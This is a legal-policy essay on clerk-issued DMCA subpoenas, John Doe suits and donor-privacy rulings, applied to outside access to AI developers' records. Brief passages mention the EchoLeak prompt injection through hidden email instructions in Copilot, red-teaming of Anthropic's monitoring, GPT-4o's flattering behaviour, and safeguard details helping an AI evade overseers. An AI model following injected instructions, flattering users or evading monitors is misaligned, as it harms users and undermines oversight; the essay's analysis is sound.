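# Lessons from Subpoena, Records-Request and Whistleblower Laws for Access to AI Developers' Information

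## Low-threshold disclosure powers and the records AI developers hold

A low-threshold disclosure power lets a person or an agency obtain someone else's information after offering very little justification, often before any judge has looked at the request. American law gives many such powers to copyright owners, state attorneys general, trial lawyers, journalists and private citizens. Legislators are now writing similar powers to obtain information from the companies that build advanced AI systems. The proposed TRAIN Act would have court clerks issue subpoenas for AI training records, and California already requires developers to report certain safety incidents. The older powers have been used for decades, and their history is the closest thing to evidence of how the new ones will work.

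Section 512(h) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives copyright owners a quick way to get the name of someone who has posted their work online under a screen name from the website host that knows it. The owner files three papers with the clerk of any federal district court: a copy of the infringement notice, a draft subpoena, and a sworn declaration that the name will be used only to protect copyright. If the papers are in order, the clerk must sign the subpoena, according to the statutory text on govinfo, and no judge sees the request.

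Another owner has to sue an unnamed defendant, "John Doe", and ask a judge for early discovery, which is permission to collect evidence before the two sides have met to plan the case. It can demand the name from the internet provider only if the judge agrees. Judge Christen (2025), in *In re Subpoena of Internet Subscribers of Cox Communications, LLC*, described this as the process copyright owners would face without the clerk's route. Suing also costs more. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Court Fee Schedule* (December 2023) lists a fee of $52 for a document unrelated to any pending case and $405 for a new civil suit, and the second owner must also pay a lawyer to argue the motion.

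### Terms, and six questions to ask of any disclosure law

Both owners get a subpoena, a formal order to hand over documents or give testimony that a court can enforce by ordering compliance or punishing refusal. The respondent is the person or body that must disclose. The threshold is what a requester must state or prove before an order issues. Prior review means that a judge or other independent person checks the merits of the request before the order issues.

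The clerk's duty to issue the subpoena is ministerial, meaning that the clerk must issue it once the paperwork is in order. In 2003, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia defined a ministerial duty in *In re Verizon Internet Services, Inc., Subpoena Enforcement Matter* as one "in respect to which nothing is left to discretion", a definition it took from an 1866 Supreme Court case. The court added that no judge acts until the copyright owner moves to enforce the subpoena or the provider asks a court to quash (cancel) it. An appeals court later overturned the ruling on the question of which providers the statute covers, but Judge Christen described the clerk's role in the same way in 2025.

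A law can provide for review before disclosure and still set a fairly low threshold. In *Strike 3 Holdings, LLC v. John Doe* (Rao, 2020), a producer of adult films sought the name of the person behind one internet address. The trial judge refused, citing the nature of the films, the risk of accusing the wrong person and the company's practice of filing thousands of lawsuits. The appeals court reversed. Judge Rao wrote that at this stage a judge considers whether the information is relevant to the claim and proportional to the needs of the case, not how strong the accusation is. This check still stops some requests. In 2014 the same court rejected a request for the names of hundreds of people with no apparent connection to the district where the plaintiff had sued.

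Some of the harm comes before anyone hands anything over. A chilling effect is the lawful speech, association or reporting that people give up because they fear exposure or cost. The US Supreme Court addressed this problem on April 29, 2026, in a case about an administrative subpoena, which an agency official usually issues under a statute and outside any lawsuit. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded 28 categories of documents from First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centers, including the names and employers of everyone who had donated other than through one particular web page. The state argued that the subpoena had no force until a state court enforced it, and that a court could order the names kept from the public. All nine justices disagreed. Such a demand deters donors from the moment an official makes it and for as long as it stands, according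 to the law firm DLA Piper's case summary, *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026). Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026) quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch's statement that the demand deters donors even if only officials would see their names.

The decision is limited as evidence because it settled only that First Choice may sue in federal court, and the justices reasoned from what a donor would reasonably fear, without a count of donors lost.

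Six questions are enough to describe any of these laws and to compare one with another:

1. Who may ask?
2. What must they show?
3. Who checks the request first?
4. Who is told, and may they object?
5. What may the recipient do with the material?
6. What does misuse cost?

A John Doe suit gives unusually full answers. In February 2025 the same film producer asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia for another subscriber's name, and the judge's opinion in *Strike 3 Holdings, LLC v. John Doe* covers nearly the whole list. The producer had already filed a lawsuit, and it had to satisfy the judge that its request was relevant and proportionate and that it believed in good faith that the defendant was within the court's jurisdiction. The internet provider had to warn the subscriber at least 21 business days before releasing the name, and to preserve the data while the court decided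 any motion to quash. The producer could use the name only to protect the rights it was suing over, and could not publish it for the first 30 days. The judge took this care because the person who pays for a connection may not be the one who copied the film, and an innocent subscriber might settle just to avoid the publicity.

That subscriber was an affected third party, meaning someone whose identity or secrets are in the records but to whom the order is not addressed. Affected third parties depend heavily on notice. In *Court Orders Unmasking Subpoena of Alleged Infringers*, Goldman (2021) discussed a clerk-issued subpoena that a group of bloggers had fought, and could not tell how they had learned of it. The restriction on what the producer could do with the name was a use limit. The clerk's route also has one, in the requester's sworn declaration, but Goldman, a law professor, saw no practical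 way to enforce it and could not think of anyone who had tried. A use limit does little if nobody can detect a breach and penalize the offender.

### Whose secret the respondent holds

Recipients may comply with or resist the same order, depending on whose secret is at stake. An intermediary asked for a customer's identity usually gives it up. In the case before Judge Christen, the film company Capstone Studios wanted the names behind 29 internet addresses that appeared to be sharing its film *Fall*. Their provider, Cox, notified the subscribers. One wrote to the court that he had not downloaded the film and had left his wireless router without a password. Cox gave Capstone the other 28 names. A magistrate judge then found the subpoena invalid on a ground that neither Capstone nor the subscriber had raised, and Cox appeared in court only after that. The appeals court agreed that the subpoena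 was invalid, but Capstone already had the 28 names.

Nothing in this suggests that Cox acted in bad faith. Complying cost it little money, and the names were not its own secret. Goldman observes that services usually comply with these subpoenas automatically. Verizon is the best-known exception. In 2002 and 2003 it fought two subpoenas from the recording industry's trade association, arguing that they violated its users' right to speak anonymously. A provider may therefore fight a subpoena, but its customers cannot count on it.

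A government office that holds a company's papers has more mixed incentives. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that laws in California and New York provide for confidential quarterly summaries in which developers tell the state about catastrophic risks from the AI models they use internally. The office would lose no sales if such a summary came out, but it may still want to refuse a request for one, because it needs companies to keep reporting candidly or because the papers would show what officials knew and when. The company is now the affected third party, and it depends on the office's willingness to defend its secrets.

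A company has strong reasons to resist disclosing its own secrets. First Choice received its subpoena in 2023 and was still in court three years later. AI developers have at least as strong a motive. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they learn from incidents, and Charnock and colleagues list the reasons: rivals could copy their methods, attackers could study their defenses, and regulators or the public could conclude that the safeguards are weak. Charnock and colleagues still think developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, since a written record can be used against them later. But that deterrent depends on someone discovering the deception, and Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly verify a report without access to the models and systems behind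 it.

The lack of prior review therefore causes different problems depending on whose information is sought. When a provider complies with a request for a customer's records, the customer may lose his anonymity without a judge ever seeing the request. When the request is for a developer's own records, the developer will send its lawyers to court. A judge will then probably see the request even if the statute doesn't provide for review, and the requester will face delay and expense. Safeguards built for the first situation may do little in the second. AI developers can be in both situations at once, because their files hold customers' secrets alongside their own. A developer could fight to protect its training methods but give up a user's conversation without much protest. It could also cite the user's privacy as grounds for handing over nothing.

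### What is in a developer's files

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, reduces transparency policy to two issues: what information developers should disclose, and to whom. It often favors disclosure to the public, since citizens, journalists and academics tend to notice technological harms first, but it accepts that some material may be better confined to an agency or a trusted auditor. The right audience depends on the kind of record. Eight kinds matter most here: training records, evaluation results, incident logs, internal investigations, user conversations, staff names, security details and model weights. Safety records are those that document the risks of a developer's systems, such as evaluation results, incident logs and internal investigations.

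Training records describe the data that went into a model and how the developer got it. Copyright owners want these records so they can find out whether their work was used. Bommasani and colleagues say access would also help competitors shut out by exclusive data licenses, and anyone checking for child sexual abuse material or for "poisoned" data planted by an attacker. In a 2024 index that they cite, major developers scored 32% on average for openness about their data sources. A wrongful release could hurt people who never dealt with the company. Ezell and colleagues note that training data may include personal details, confidential material and information useful for designing biological weapons. Releasing a list of data sources would carry much less of that danger than releasing the data itself, though the list could still reveal commercial strategy.

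Evaluation results show what a model can do and how it behaves, which gives regulators and businesses that build on the model an early indication of its effects. Regulators and businesses can also read too much into a good score, so Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know how much access outside testers had and whether the developer paid them. An early leak mainly harms the developer, because rivals learn about an unreleased model. Charnock and colleagues also warn of a wider effect, in which news that one company has shifted a lot of computing power to internal research could push the others to speed up. They suggest giving some of this material to auditors and regulators first and publishing it after a short delay.

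Incident logs are a harder case for disclosure. For an AI agent, a system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks by itself, a complete log holds the user's requests, the developer's standing instructions, the web pages and files the agent read, its written reasoning and every action it took. Investigators need most of this. Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an attacker to extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories described what happened but left out the material that would show why Copilot followed those instructions. Such details could help other developers and their customers, but they could also help an attacker repeat the attack on an unpatched system, and the log may expose a user who did nothing wrong. Ezell and colleagues propose including a redacted log in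 the incident report and keeping the complete one for investigators who ask. Some of these events will be critical safety incidents, which developers must report by law, although each statute defines the term differently.

User conversations appear in those logs and are also stored separately in bulk. A person harmed by a chatbot's advice may need the transcript to prove it, and investigators may need many transcripts to find a pattern. But a wrongful release hurts the user, and people who expect strangers to read their questions may stop asking about their health or legal troubles. This chilling effect would resemble the one in the First Choice case, though no court has measured it. Often the developer has no transcript to disclose. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years where it had detected a policy violation,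 while some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing unless the law required it. Access granted in the third month after a conversation may therefore yield no transcript.

Internal investigations can explain model behavior that logs only record. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which eventually suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. Other developers, regulators and injured users could learn from such a finding, but disclosing it exposes the developer to embarrassment and lawsuits. Perhaps the most serious objection to easy access is that companies that expect to publish unfavorable findings may avoid looking closely enough to make any. Charnock and colleagues raise this problem and respond that outside reviewers can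 agree to keep their reviews confidential. This preserves the incentive to investigate, but it also keeps the findings from the public.

The trade-off is easier for staff names, because outsiders can learn most of what they need without them. Outsiders have good reason to ask how many employees can use a powerful internal model and how senior they are, because the answer bears on the risk of theft or misuse by insiders and on how few people control the system. Charnock and colleagues ask for approximate numbers and levels of seniority, but treat which employees have access as sensitive. Thieves or foreign intelligence services could target a named engineer, and an employee named in an incident file could face retaliation.

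Security details describe the monitoring, filters and access controls that protect a model or catch its misbehavior. Outside experts can improve these protections. A researcher from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. But publishing the details in full would help a thief, or an AI model trying to evade its overseers. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish the safeguards meant to catch violations, which can reveal a specific weakness, from the methods that shape how a model behaves, which seldom do. They would release only redacted or general accounts of the safeguards and send the rest to trusted reviewers through secure channels.

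Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. Some developers publish their weights, which helps outside researchers by letting them inspect the model directly. If a developer keeps its weights secret and they leak, it would lose the product of an enormous investment, criminals could gain a dangerous tool, and no court order could recover the copies. An investigator reconstructing a serious incident may still need to examine the model closely. Ezell and colleagues propose letting the investigator study the weights on the developer's premises or through a restricted technical connection, without taking a copy.

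## How a court clerk issues a copyright subpoena, and how courts narrowed the power

Court clerks issue subpoenas quickly under section 512(h) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. On June 5, 2025, a lawyer for Shueisha, a Japanese manga publisher, sent a notice of infringement to Cloudflare, a company that helps websites load faster. On June 10, Shueisha asked a federal court clerk for a subpoena, and the clerk issued it two days later, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *In re DMCA Subpoena to Cloudflare, Inc.* (2025).

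### From the notice to the name

The procedure starts outside the court, when the copyright owner or its agent writes to the internet provider. Chief Judge Ginsburg (2003), in *Recording Industry Association of America, Inc. v. Verizon Internet Services, Inc.*, quoted the six elements that this notification must "substantially" include:

1. the signature of someone authorized to act for the copyright owner;
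2. the name of the copyrighted work, or a representative list if there are several on one site;
3. the infringing material "that is to be removed or access to which is to be disabled", with enough detail for the provider to find it;
4. contact details for the person complaining;
5. a statement that this person believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized;
6. a statement that the notification is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the person complaining is authorized to act for the owner.

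As worded, the perjury penalty covers only the claim to represent the owner. Nobody has to swear that the customer infringed anything.

The owner then files a copy of the notification with the clerk of any federal district court, along with a draft subpoena and the sworn declaration about how it will use the customer's name. If the clerk finds that the notification has its six elements, the subpoena is in proper form and the declaration is properly signed, the clerk "shall expeditiously issue and sign" the subpoena and return it to the owner, who delivers it to the provider. The provider must then "expeditiously" disclose the customer's identity, whether or not it has responded to the notification.

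For everything else, Congress borrowed Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs subpoenas in ordinary lawsuits. A provider or its customer may object, ask a judge to narrow or quash the subpoena, or seek sanctions against an abusive requester. The copyright owner may ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, and a provider that still refuses risks being held in contempt of court. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing owes damages to the person harmed. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia acknowledged in 2003 that a customer accused of infringement might hear nothing before the provider released his name. Unless the customer learns of the subpoena in time, only the provider can object.

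### What each side got in 1998

The subpoena was part of a larger deal. Internet providers feared that copyright owners would sue them for what their customers did, and Congress worried that this risk would discourage investment. Providers got protection from most of this liability, and in return they had to help copyright owners find and deal with infringers, according to *Safe Harbor for Service Providers Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, a report for Congress (Yeh and Jeweler, 2004).

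The protection comes as four "safe harbors", each covering a different activity. Section 512(a) covers a provider that merely carries traffic between other people's computers, known as a conduit. Section 512(b) covers caching, which means keeping temporary copies so that pages load faster. Section 512(c) covers storing material for users, as a web host does, and section 512(d) covers links and search tools. A provider that caches, stores or links must promptly remove or block infringing material when it receives a valid notification. A conduit has no such duty, but every provider that wants protection must have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts.

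Congress did not say explicitly whether the subpoena applied to conduits. The question became urgent in 1999, a year after the law passed, when peer-to-peer programs arrived. These programs let people copy songs directly from each other's computers, so the customer's internet provider carried the files without storing them.

### Verizon loses on the Constitution

On July 24, 2002, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) served a subpoena on Verizon, seeking the name of a subscriber who was offering more than 600 songs through the peer-to-peer program KaZaA. The RIAA could see the subscriber's internet address, but only Verizon could match it to a customer. Verizon refused, arguing that section 512(h) applied only to material stored on a provider's own network. In January 2003, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that reading and ordered Verizon to disclose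 the name. The RIAA served another subpoena in February, and this time Verizon challenged the statute itself.

Verizon relied mainly on Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to deciding real disputes. It argued that a subpoena carries a court's authority, so a court cannot issue one when nobody has filed a lawsuit. In April 2003 the court ruled that the clerk who issued the subpoena was performing a "quintessentially ministerial duty", not an act of the court. Chief Justice John Marshall had written in 1810 that Congress could give a clerk such a task without making it the court's act. By the time a judge became involved, the owner and the provider would have a real dispute.

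As a fallback, the court reasoned that even if issuing the subpoena was a judicial act, Congress had long told clerks to issue subpoenas without a pending federal case. It did so for contested House elections in 1798, patent proceedings in 1870 and railroad labor arbitrations in 1926. The court saw Rule 27, which lets a person preserve testimony before suing, as the closest parallel. Verizon objected that a Rule 27 petitioner must expect to bring a lawsuit and that the other side can contest the petition, while a copyright owner need not plan to sue anyone. The court thought these differences minor, because the owner has to assert infringement in good faith and the provider can fight the subpoena. This is the weaker part of the ruling, because under Rule 27 a judge decides whether the testimony is needed to prevent "a failure or delay of justice", and the copyright clerk makes no comparable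 decision.

Verizon also warned that copyright owners might swamp the clerks with tens of thousands of requests. The court called this "entirely speculative, as no such barrage of requests has occurred." That was a fair description of the past, since the RIAA had served only about 100 of these subpoenas in the four years after the law passed. But in June 2003, two months after the ruling, the RIAA announced a nationwide campaign to identify and sue people who shared files, and by December it had written to or sued several hundred of them. That is far fewer than tens of thousands, but it shows that a few years of light use reveal little about how often a power that is easy to use will be used once its main user decides to rely on it.

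The First Amendment challenge failed as well. The court accepted that the Constitution protects anonymous speech online, but found the protection "minimal" where the speech is alleged copyright infringement. Verizon wanted the kind of prompt judicial review that the Supreme Court had required when postal officials stopped allegedly obscene mail. The court replied that section 512(h) does not censor speech and reveals only a name. It found enough protection in the good-faith statement, the sworn declaration, the damages for misrepresentation and the right to go to court under Rule 45. It also reasoned that the owner must "in effect, plead a prima facie case" by claiming that it owns the copyright and that the use was unauthorized. However, no one tests those claims unless someone objects.

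The court also relied on the lack of known abuse. Verizon had no example of a subpoena from the law's first five years that had identified anyone other than an infringer, and the court would not strike down a statute over harms that had not yet happened. This was weak evidence that the law was safe, because there had been few subpoenas and a target might never learn of one.

### Verizon wins on a cross-reference

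Verizon appealed, and on December 19, 2003, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled unanimously in its favor. Chief Judge Ginsburg based his opinion on the third element of the notification and did not rule on either constitutional argument.

The clerk may issue a subpoena only if the copyright owner files a notification that meets section 512(c)(3)(A). That notification must identify material for the provider to remove or block. When people share files, the songs are stored on customers' own computers, so a provider that only carries the traffic has nothing to remove and cannot block one customer from reaching another's hard drive. The owner therefore cannot write a valid notification to such a provider, and the clerk cannot issue a valid subpoena. The RIAA's notification, for example, asked Verizon to "remove or disable access to the infringing sound files via your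 system", which Verizon could not do.

The RIAA argued that Verizon could disable access by closing the subscriber's account. Ginsburg disagreed because Congress had listed blocking infringing material and closing an account as separate remedies in section 512(j). The RIAA also argued that its notification was good enough because it "substantially" contained the required information. But the committee reports had explained that word with examples such as a misspelled name or an outdated area code, and the RIAA had identified no material that Verizon could remove.

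The RIAA also relied on the statute's broad definition of "service provider", which includes companies that only offer internet access. Ginsburg said this argument "borders upon the silly", because the copyright owner would still need a valid notification however many companies counted as providers. He sympathized with the RIAA's complaint that the court's reading left most online piracy untouched, but he thought Congress should update the law, which it had written before peer-to-peer software existed.

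### The copyright owners' best case

RIAA's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2004), which asked the Supreme Court to take the case, makes a stronger argument than Ginsburg's dismissal suggests. Under the 1998 deal, conduits received a safe harbor like everyone else, and the RIAA argued that identifying infringers was part of what they owed in return. It quoted the Justice Department's view that, on the D.C. Circuit's reading, conduits had given "nothing" in exchange for their immunity. The US Copyright Office also read the subpoena power as covering every provider.

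The petition also argues from the statute's text. Congress wrote two definitions of "service provider", a narrow one for conduits and a broad one for the rest of section 512, and the broad one governs the subpoena. If Congress had wanted to exclude conduits, it could have done so in a few words, and it seems odd to do it through a reference to the contents of a notice. The RIAA argued that the phrase about removal is there because the same notice also triggers the takedown duty of hosts and search engines. When an owner uses the notice to get a subpoena, its purpose is to show good grounds for believing that someone infringed. The RIAA also relied on section 512(h)(5), which requires a provider to disclose the name "regardless of whether the service provider responds to the notification". On its argument, a provider's inability to take something down should not matter if the provider must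 comply even when it ignores the takedown request.

The history also supports the RIAA's position. Before 1998, people were already trading pirated files from home computers by email and through electronic bulletin boards, and Congress heard testimony about it. In 1996 the general counsel of CompuServe, then one of the largest providers, proposed that providers should help identify whoever controlled infringing content that was not on their own facilities, after a subpoena if necessary. Congress knew that infringing files could pass through a provider that never stored them, though Ginsburg was right that it had not foreseen KaZaA.

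The copyright owners therefore had much the better argument about the statute's purpose, but not about its text. Section 512(h)(5) also makes the duty to disclose depend on receiving a notification "described in" section 512(c)(3)(A), so the same missing element matters there too. And "nothing" was an exaggeration, because conduits must still close the accounts of repeat infringers to keep their protection. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on October 12, 2004, according to a press release by the law firm Wiley Rein (2005).

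### Charter: the names go out before the ruling

The same dispute was already under way in Missouri. In the fall of 2003 the RIAA obtained subpoenas for the names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses of about 200 customers of Charter Communications, a cable company. On November 17 the trial judge refused to quash the subpoenas, although she excluded the phone numbers. She gave Charter four days to identify the 150 customers who had received notice and until December 1 for the rest. Charter asked the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, to put the order on hold. The court refused on the day of the first deadline, and Charter handed over the information. The D.C. Circuit decided *Verizon* four weeks later.

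On January 4, 2005, the Eighth Circuit ruled for Charter by two votes to one. Judge Bye (2005), in *In re Charter Communications, Inc., Subpoena Enforcement Matter*, adopted Ginsburg's reasoning and sent the case back so that the trial judge could order the RIAA to return the information, keep no record of it and stop using it. He noted that until then nothing had prevented the RIAA from using the information. The RIAA had already held the names for more than 13 months, and such an order could not undo the identifications.

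Bye also wrote that the court had "some concern" that Congress might be invading the judiciary's constitutional power by compelling a clerk to invoke the court's authority and issue a subpoena. He thought Charter had at least a plausible constitutional argument that a real dispute must already exist when a subpoena is issued. But he stressed that the court was not deciding either question, so these remarks are not binding.

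In her dissent, Judge Murphy challenged the majority on both the statute's wording and the Constitution. The third element refers to material "claimed to be infringing or to be the subject of infringing activity" before it mentions removal. She read the "or" as creating two categories, with removal relevant only to the second. On that reading, an owner could send a conduit a valid notification simply by identifying material that it claimed was infringing. On the Constitution, she agreed with the 2003 district court that the clerk's task was ministerial, and said the majority had never explained what made it judicial. She also rejected Charter's claim that the subpoena conflicted with a federal law protecting cable customers' privacy, because section 512(h) requires disclosure "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

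Bye noted for the majority that copyright owners could instead file John Doe suits, and that many were already pending. Murphy called such suits costly, slow and contrary to what Congress intended. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Eighth Circuit Rejects RIAA's Use Of DMCA Subpoenas To Identify P2P File Sharers* (2005), a law firm's note on the decision, reports that most copyright owners had already given up clerk-issued subpoenas against file sharers in 2004 and turned to John Doe suits. The two rulings thus moved the pursuit of file sharers to a procedure in which a judge has to approve the request for names.

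### Cox: the argument returns after 20 years

The Ninth Circuit had not yet ruled on the question when a clerk in Hawaii issued Capstone Studios' subpoena in April 2023, seeking the identities of 29 Cox customers. One customer objected, Cox identified the other 28, and a magistrate judge found the subpoena invalid that August. The Ninth Circuit agreed in August 2025. Judge Christen followed *Verizon* and *Charter*, and also answered some arguments that those courts had not considered.

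Capstone's expert described two ways for a provider to block infringing material without closing an account. The provider could discard traffic headed for the address of a computer sharing the film, or close the ports (numbered channels) that file-sharing software normally uses. Christen replied that these steps affect only the provider's own customers, and that because everyone else could still reach the film, the provider would not have disabled access to it in the sense Congress meant.

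She also rejected Murphy's reading of the word "or", which Capstone had taken up. A qualifying phrase that follows a parallel list normally applies to every item in it, and she saw no reason for Congress to require removal of one category of infringing material but not the other.

Capstone's remaining argument relied on section 512(d), the safe harbor for links and search tools, because both sides accepted that subpoenas can reach providers that supply those. It argued that Cox "linked" customers to infringing films by giving them internet addresses and connecting them to the network. Christen answered that, by that logic, every internet provider links its customers to everything online, which would make the separate safe harbor for conduits redundant. Cox's advertising of cloud storage did not matter either, because the test is what a provider did in the infringement at issue, and Cox had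 not stored this film.

The RIAA's position had shifted by then. *Brief of Amici Curiae Motion Picture Association, Inc. and Recording Industry Association of America* (2024) supported neither side and took no position on whether the courts had decided *Verizon* and *Charter* correctly. The associations were more concerned with keeping section 512(d) available as a basis for subpoenas. Many pirate sites hide behind reverse proxies, services that answer visitors in place of the site's own server, and often only the proxy service can identify the site's operator. A broad ruling that internet addresses can never be "links" might put those services beyond the reach of subpoenas.

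The brief also explains why the subpoena remained valuable after the industry could no longer use it against conduits. In 2023 the RIAA used it against Discord, a chat platform, over a server called "AI Hub" where anonymous users were uploading unauthorized copies of recorded music. The associations credit the subpoenas with ending the uploads quickly and cheaply. That is the industry's own account, but the value of speed is hard to dispute, because a pirate site can reopen under a new name a day after a court shuts it down and a John Doe suit takes much longer.

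Christen sympathized with Capstone's complaint that suing thousands of subscribers is not a workable way to police file sharing, but like Ginsburg she left the remedy to Congress. She gave no instruction about the 28 names Capstone already had.

### A technical line, and who has to prove it

Two months later, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied *Cox* and reached the opposite result. The man behind the two manga websites, appearing as John Doe, asked the court to quash Shueisha's subpoena, arguing that Cloudflare was a conduit because it had only directed and delivered traffic for his sites. Shueisha answered that Cloudflare kept cached copies of web pages on its own servers, and submitted screenshots from Cloudflare's website describing the practice. The judge found this sufficient because she had no admissible evidence to the contrary. She would not consider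 Doe's declaration because he had filed it anonymously, and an unnamed witness cannot be held to a penalty for perjury.

Doe was trying to keep his name secret, but the court would not accept his testimony without it. Cloudflare could have described its service in detail, but the order records no evidence from the company. On October 14, 2025, the judge refused to quash the subpoena but told the parties to draft an order barring anyone from disclosing or using Doe's identity for unrelated purposes. That is a firmer limit on use than the requester's declaration, and Doe obtained it only because he knew about the subpoena and went to court.

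RIAA had predicted disputes like this one in its 2004 petition. It said that copyright owners usually cannot tell from outside where a file is stored, so the D.C. Circuit's rule would lead to side litigation over a fact that has little to do with whether anyone infringed. The Cox case took more than two years to settle what the provider had done, and the Cloudflare order depended on a few screenshots.

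The line would also be a strange way to protect anonymity. A copyright owner must now go through a judge to identify someone who shares a film from a home computer, but can still identify someone who posts an essay on a hosted website with only a clerk's signature. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia observed in April 2003 that both groups have identical interests in staying anonymous and that Verizon's reading would protect only one of them. The appeals courts based the line on the cross-reference to the takedown notice, not on its effect on speech.

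Eight of the nine appeals judges in these three cases agreed on what that cross-reference means, so the limit is secure for now. But Congress could remove it with a short amendment, and it would not apply to a new law that gave clerks a similar duty, as the TRAIN Act would, unless the drafters included an equivalent condition. The constitutional questions are still unsettled. Challengers relying on Article III could cite the doubt that the Eighth Circuit expressed but did not resolve, and the law's defenders could cite Murphy's dissent and a trial court ruling that the D.C. Circuit reversed on other grounds.

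## Mistaken and abusive copyright subpoenas

When the district court in Washington upheld the clerk-issued subpoena in April 2003, Verizon could not name anyone whom a subpoena had wrongly identified. By the end of September, critics could cite two cases. MIT had named a student who was apparently abroad during the alleged copying, and record companies had sued a 65-year-old woman over software her computer could not run.

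Both cases are on a list by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that wanted judges to oversee these subpoenas. EFF (2003) gave 12 examples of error and abuse, but seven of them involve only takedown notices, which do not reveal anyone's name. In one of those seven, the RIAA accused Penn State's astronomy department of distributing songs by the singer Usher, after confusing him with a professor named Peter Usher. The mistake nearly forced the department's servers offline during exams. Unlike the removal of a file, which a provider can restore, the disclosure of a name cannot be reversed.

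The other five entries involve subpoenas, and later cases provide more examples. Some subpoenas resulted from honest mistakes about who had copied what. In others, a copyright owner with a real interest asked for more than the law allowed. In still others, the copyright claim looks like a pretext for finding out who was speaking.

### Mistaken identity

Seven record labels sued the woman, Sarah Ward of Massachusetts, based on KaZaA screenshots and a name and address that Comcast had supplied in response to a subpoena. Ward owned only a Macintosh, which could not run KaZaA, and the labels dropped the case. A judge who reviewed the subpoena beforehand would probably have approved it, because screenshots like these don't show when an IP address has been traced to the wrong household. Notice and a few weeks to reply would have protected Ward better than prior review, because she could have explained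 the mistake in a short letter.

The MIT student was notified, but the notice did not keep his name from the RIAA. The RIAA's first subpoena, in July 2003, gave the university two days to identify him. MIT asked a judge to quash it, arguing that it came from the wrong court and left no time for the written notice that a federal student privacy law requires. The judge did so, but the RIAA obtained another subpoena, and MIT warned the student and then named him, according to MIT News' *MIT complies with RIAA subpoena*. The university told the RIAA that its records showed only who had registered the internet address, and that it had not determined whether he had infringed anything. EFF reports that he had been out of the country and said he did not own a computer. He could have gone to court himself, but he would have had to act quickly and probably hire a lawyer. He needed a way to put a simple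 objection to someone neutral, without paying a lawyer, before MIT released his name.

### Asking for too much

The first MIT subpoena was one of more than 1,600 that the RIAA had served from the federal court in Washington by September 2003, many of them on recipients over 100 miles away. Boston College, which had received requests about three students, objected as well. Judge Joseph Tauro ruled that federal rules did not allow the RIAA to serve Washington subpoenas in Massachusetts, according to an Associated Press story that Mihalik (2003) posted to an MIT mailing list. Other distant recipients could have raised the same objection, but it only delayed disclosure. The RIAA went to the clerk in Boston and had the MIT student's name within weeks.

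Titan Media, a pornography producer, used a single subpoena to ask Pacific Bell's internet service to identify the customers behind 59 internet addresses. It dropped the request when the provider said it would fight. Pacific Bell moved these addresses from customer to customer, so a mistake about the time of the copying could identify the wrong customer. Requiring a separate fee and explanation for each name would have discouraged a request like this. EFF's account comes from Pacific Bell's complaint in a lawsuit against the RIAA, so it gives only one party's version.

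On November 27, 2002, Wal-Mart obtained a subpoena for the name of someone who had posted its Thanksgiving sale information on FatWallet, a site where shoppers compared prices. The subpoena rested on a legal mistake, because copyright does not protect facts such as prices. A judge could have spotted the problem by reading the request. According to DWW's *Walmart obtains court order over posting of its advertising circular*, a law firm's note, Wal-Mart claimed rights in the advertising circular, not in the prices alone. That argument would be stronger against someone who had copied the circular's pictures and layout than against someone who had typed out a list of prices. McCullagh's *FatWallet fights back against silly DMCA claim* (2002) reported that FatWallet's lawyers threatened to go to court, and Wal-Mart backed down within about a week. Several other retailers sent FatWallet takedown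 notices on the same theory, but only Wal-Mart tried to identify a poster.

### Copyright as a pretext

In October 2020 an anonymous Twitter user known as MoneyBags posted six tweets mocking the wealth and alleged love life of Brian Sheth, a private equity billionaire. Each included a photograph of a woman. Days later a company called Bayside Advisory told Twitter that it owned the photographs. The company registered the copyrights four days later and then obtained a subpoena for the user's name.

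Twitter fought the subpoena and lost at first. A magistrate judge invited MoneyBags to submit evidence anonymously, heard nothing, and ordered Twitter to comply because she had too little information to rule out infringement. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reversed her in *Order Granting Motion to Quash; Denying Motion to Compel* (2022). As far as he could tell, Bayside had not existed before the month of the tweets and had never registered another copyright. Its lawyer could name only one contact there, a "Mr. Kaufman", and did not know whether anyone at the company knew Sheth. Bayside also had little to gain from a copyright suit, because Twitter had already removed the photographs and the late registration limited any damages. Chhabria offered the company a hearing to explain itself, and it declined.

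Nobody established who was behind Bayside, so pretext remains only a strong suspicion. Two judges reached opposite results on the same request, largely because the magistrate judge held the lack of evidence against the speaker and Chhabria held it against Bayside. Review by a judge would not have been enough to protect the speaker without a rule that the requester must produce the evidence. Chhabria noted that MoneyBags had not tweeted since the court ordered Twitter to tell him about the case. This is only one person's silence, but it is more direct evidence of a chilling effect than most of these disputes provide.

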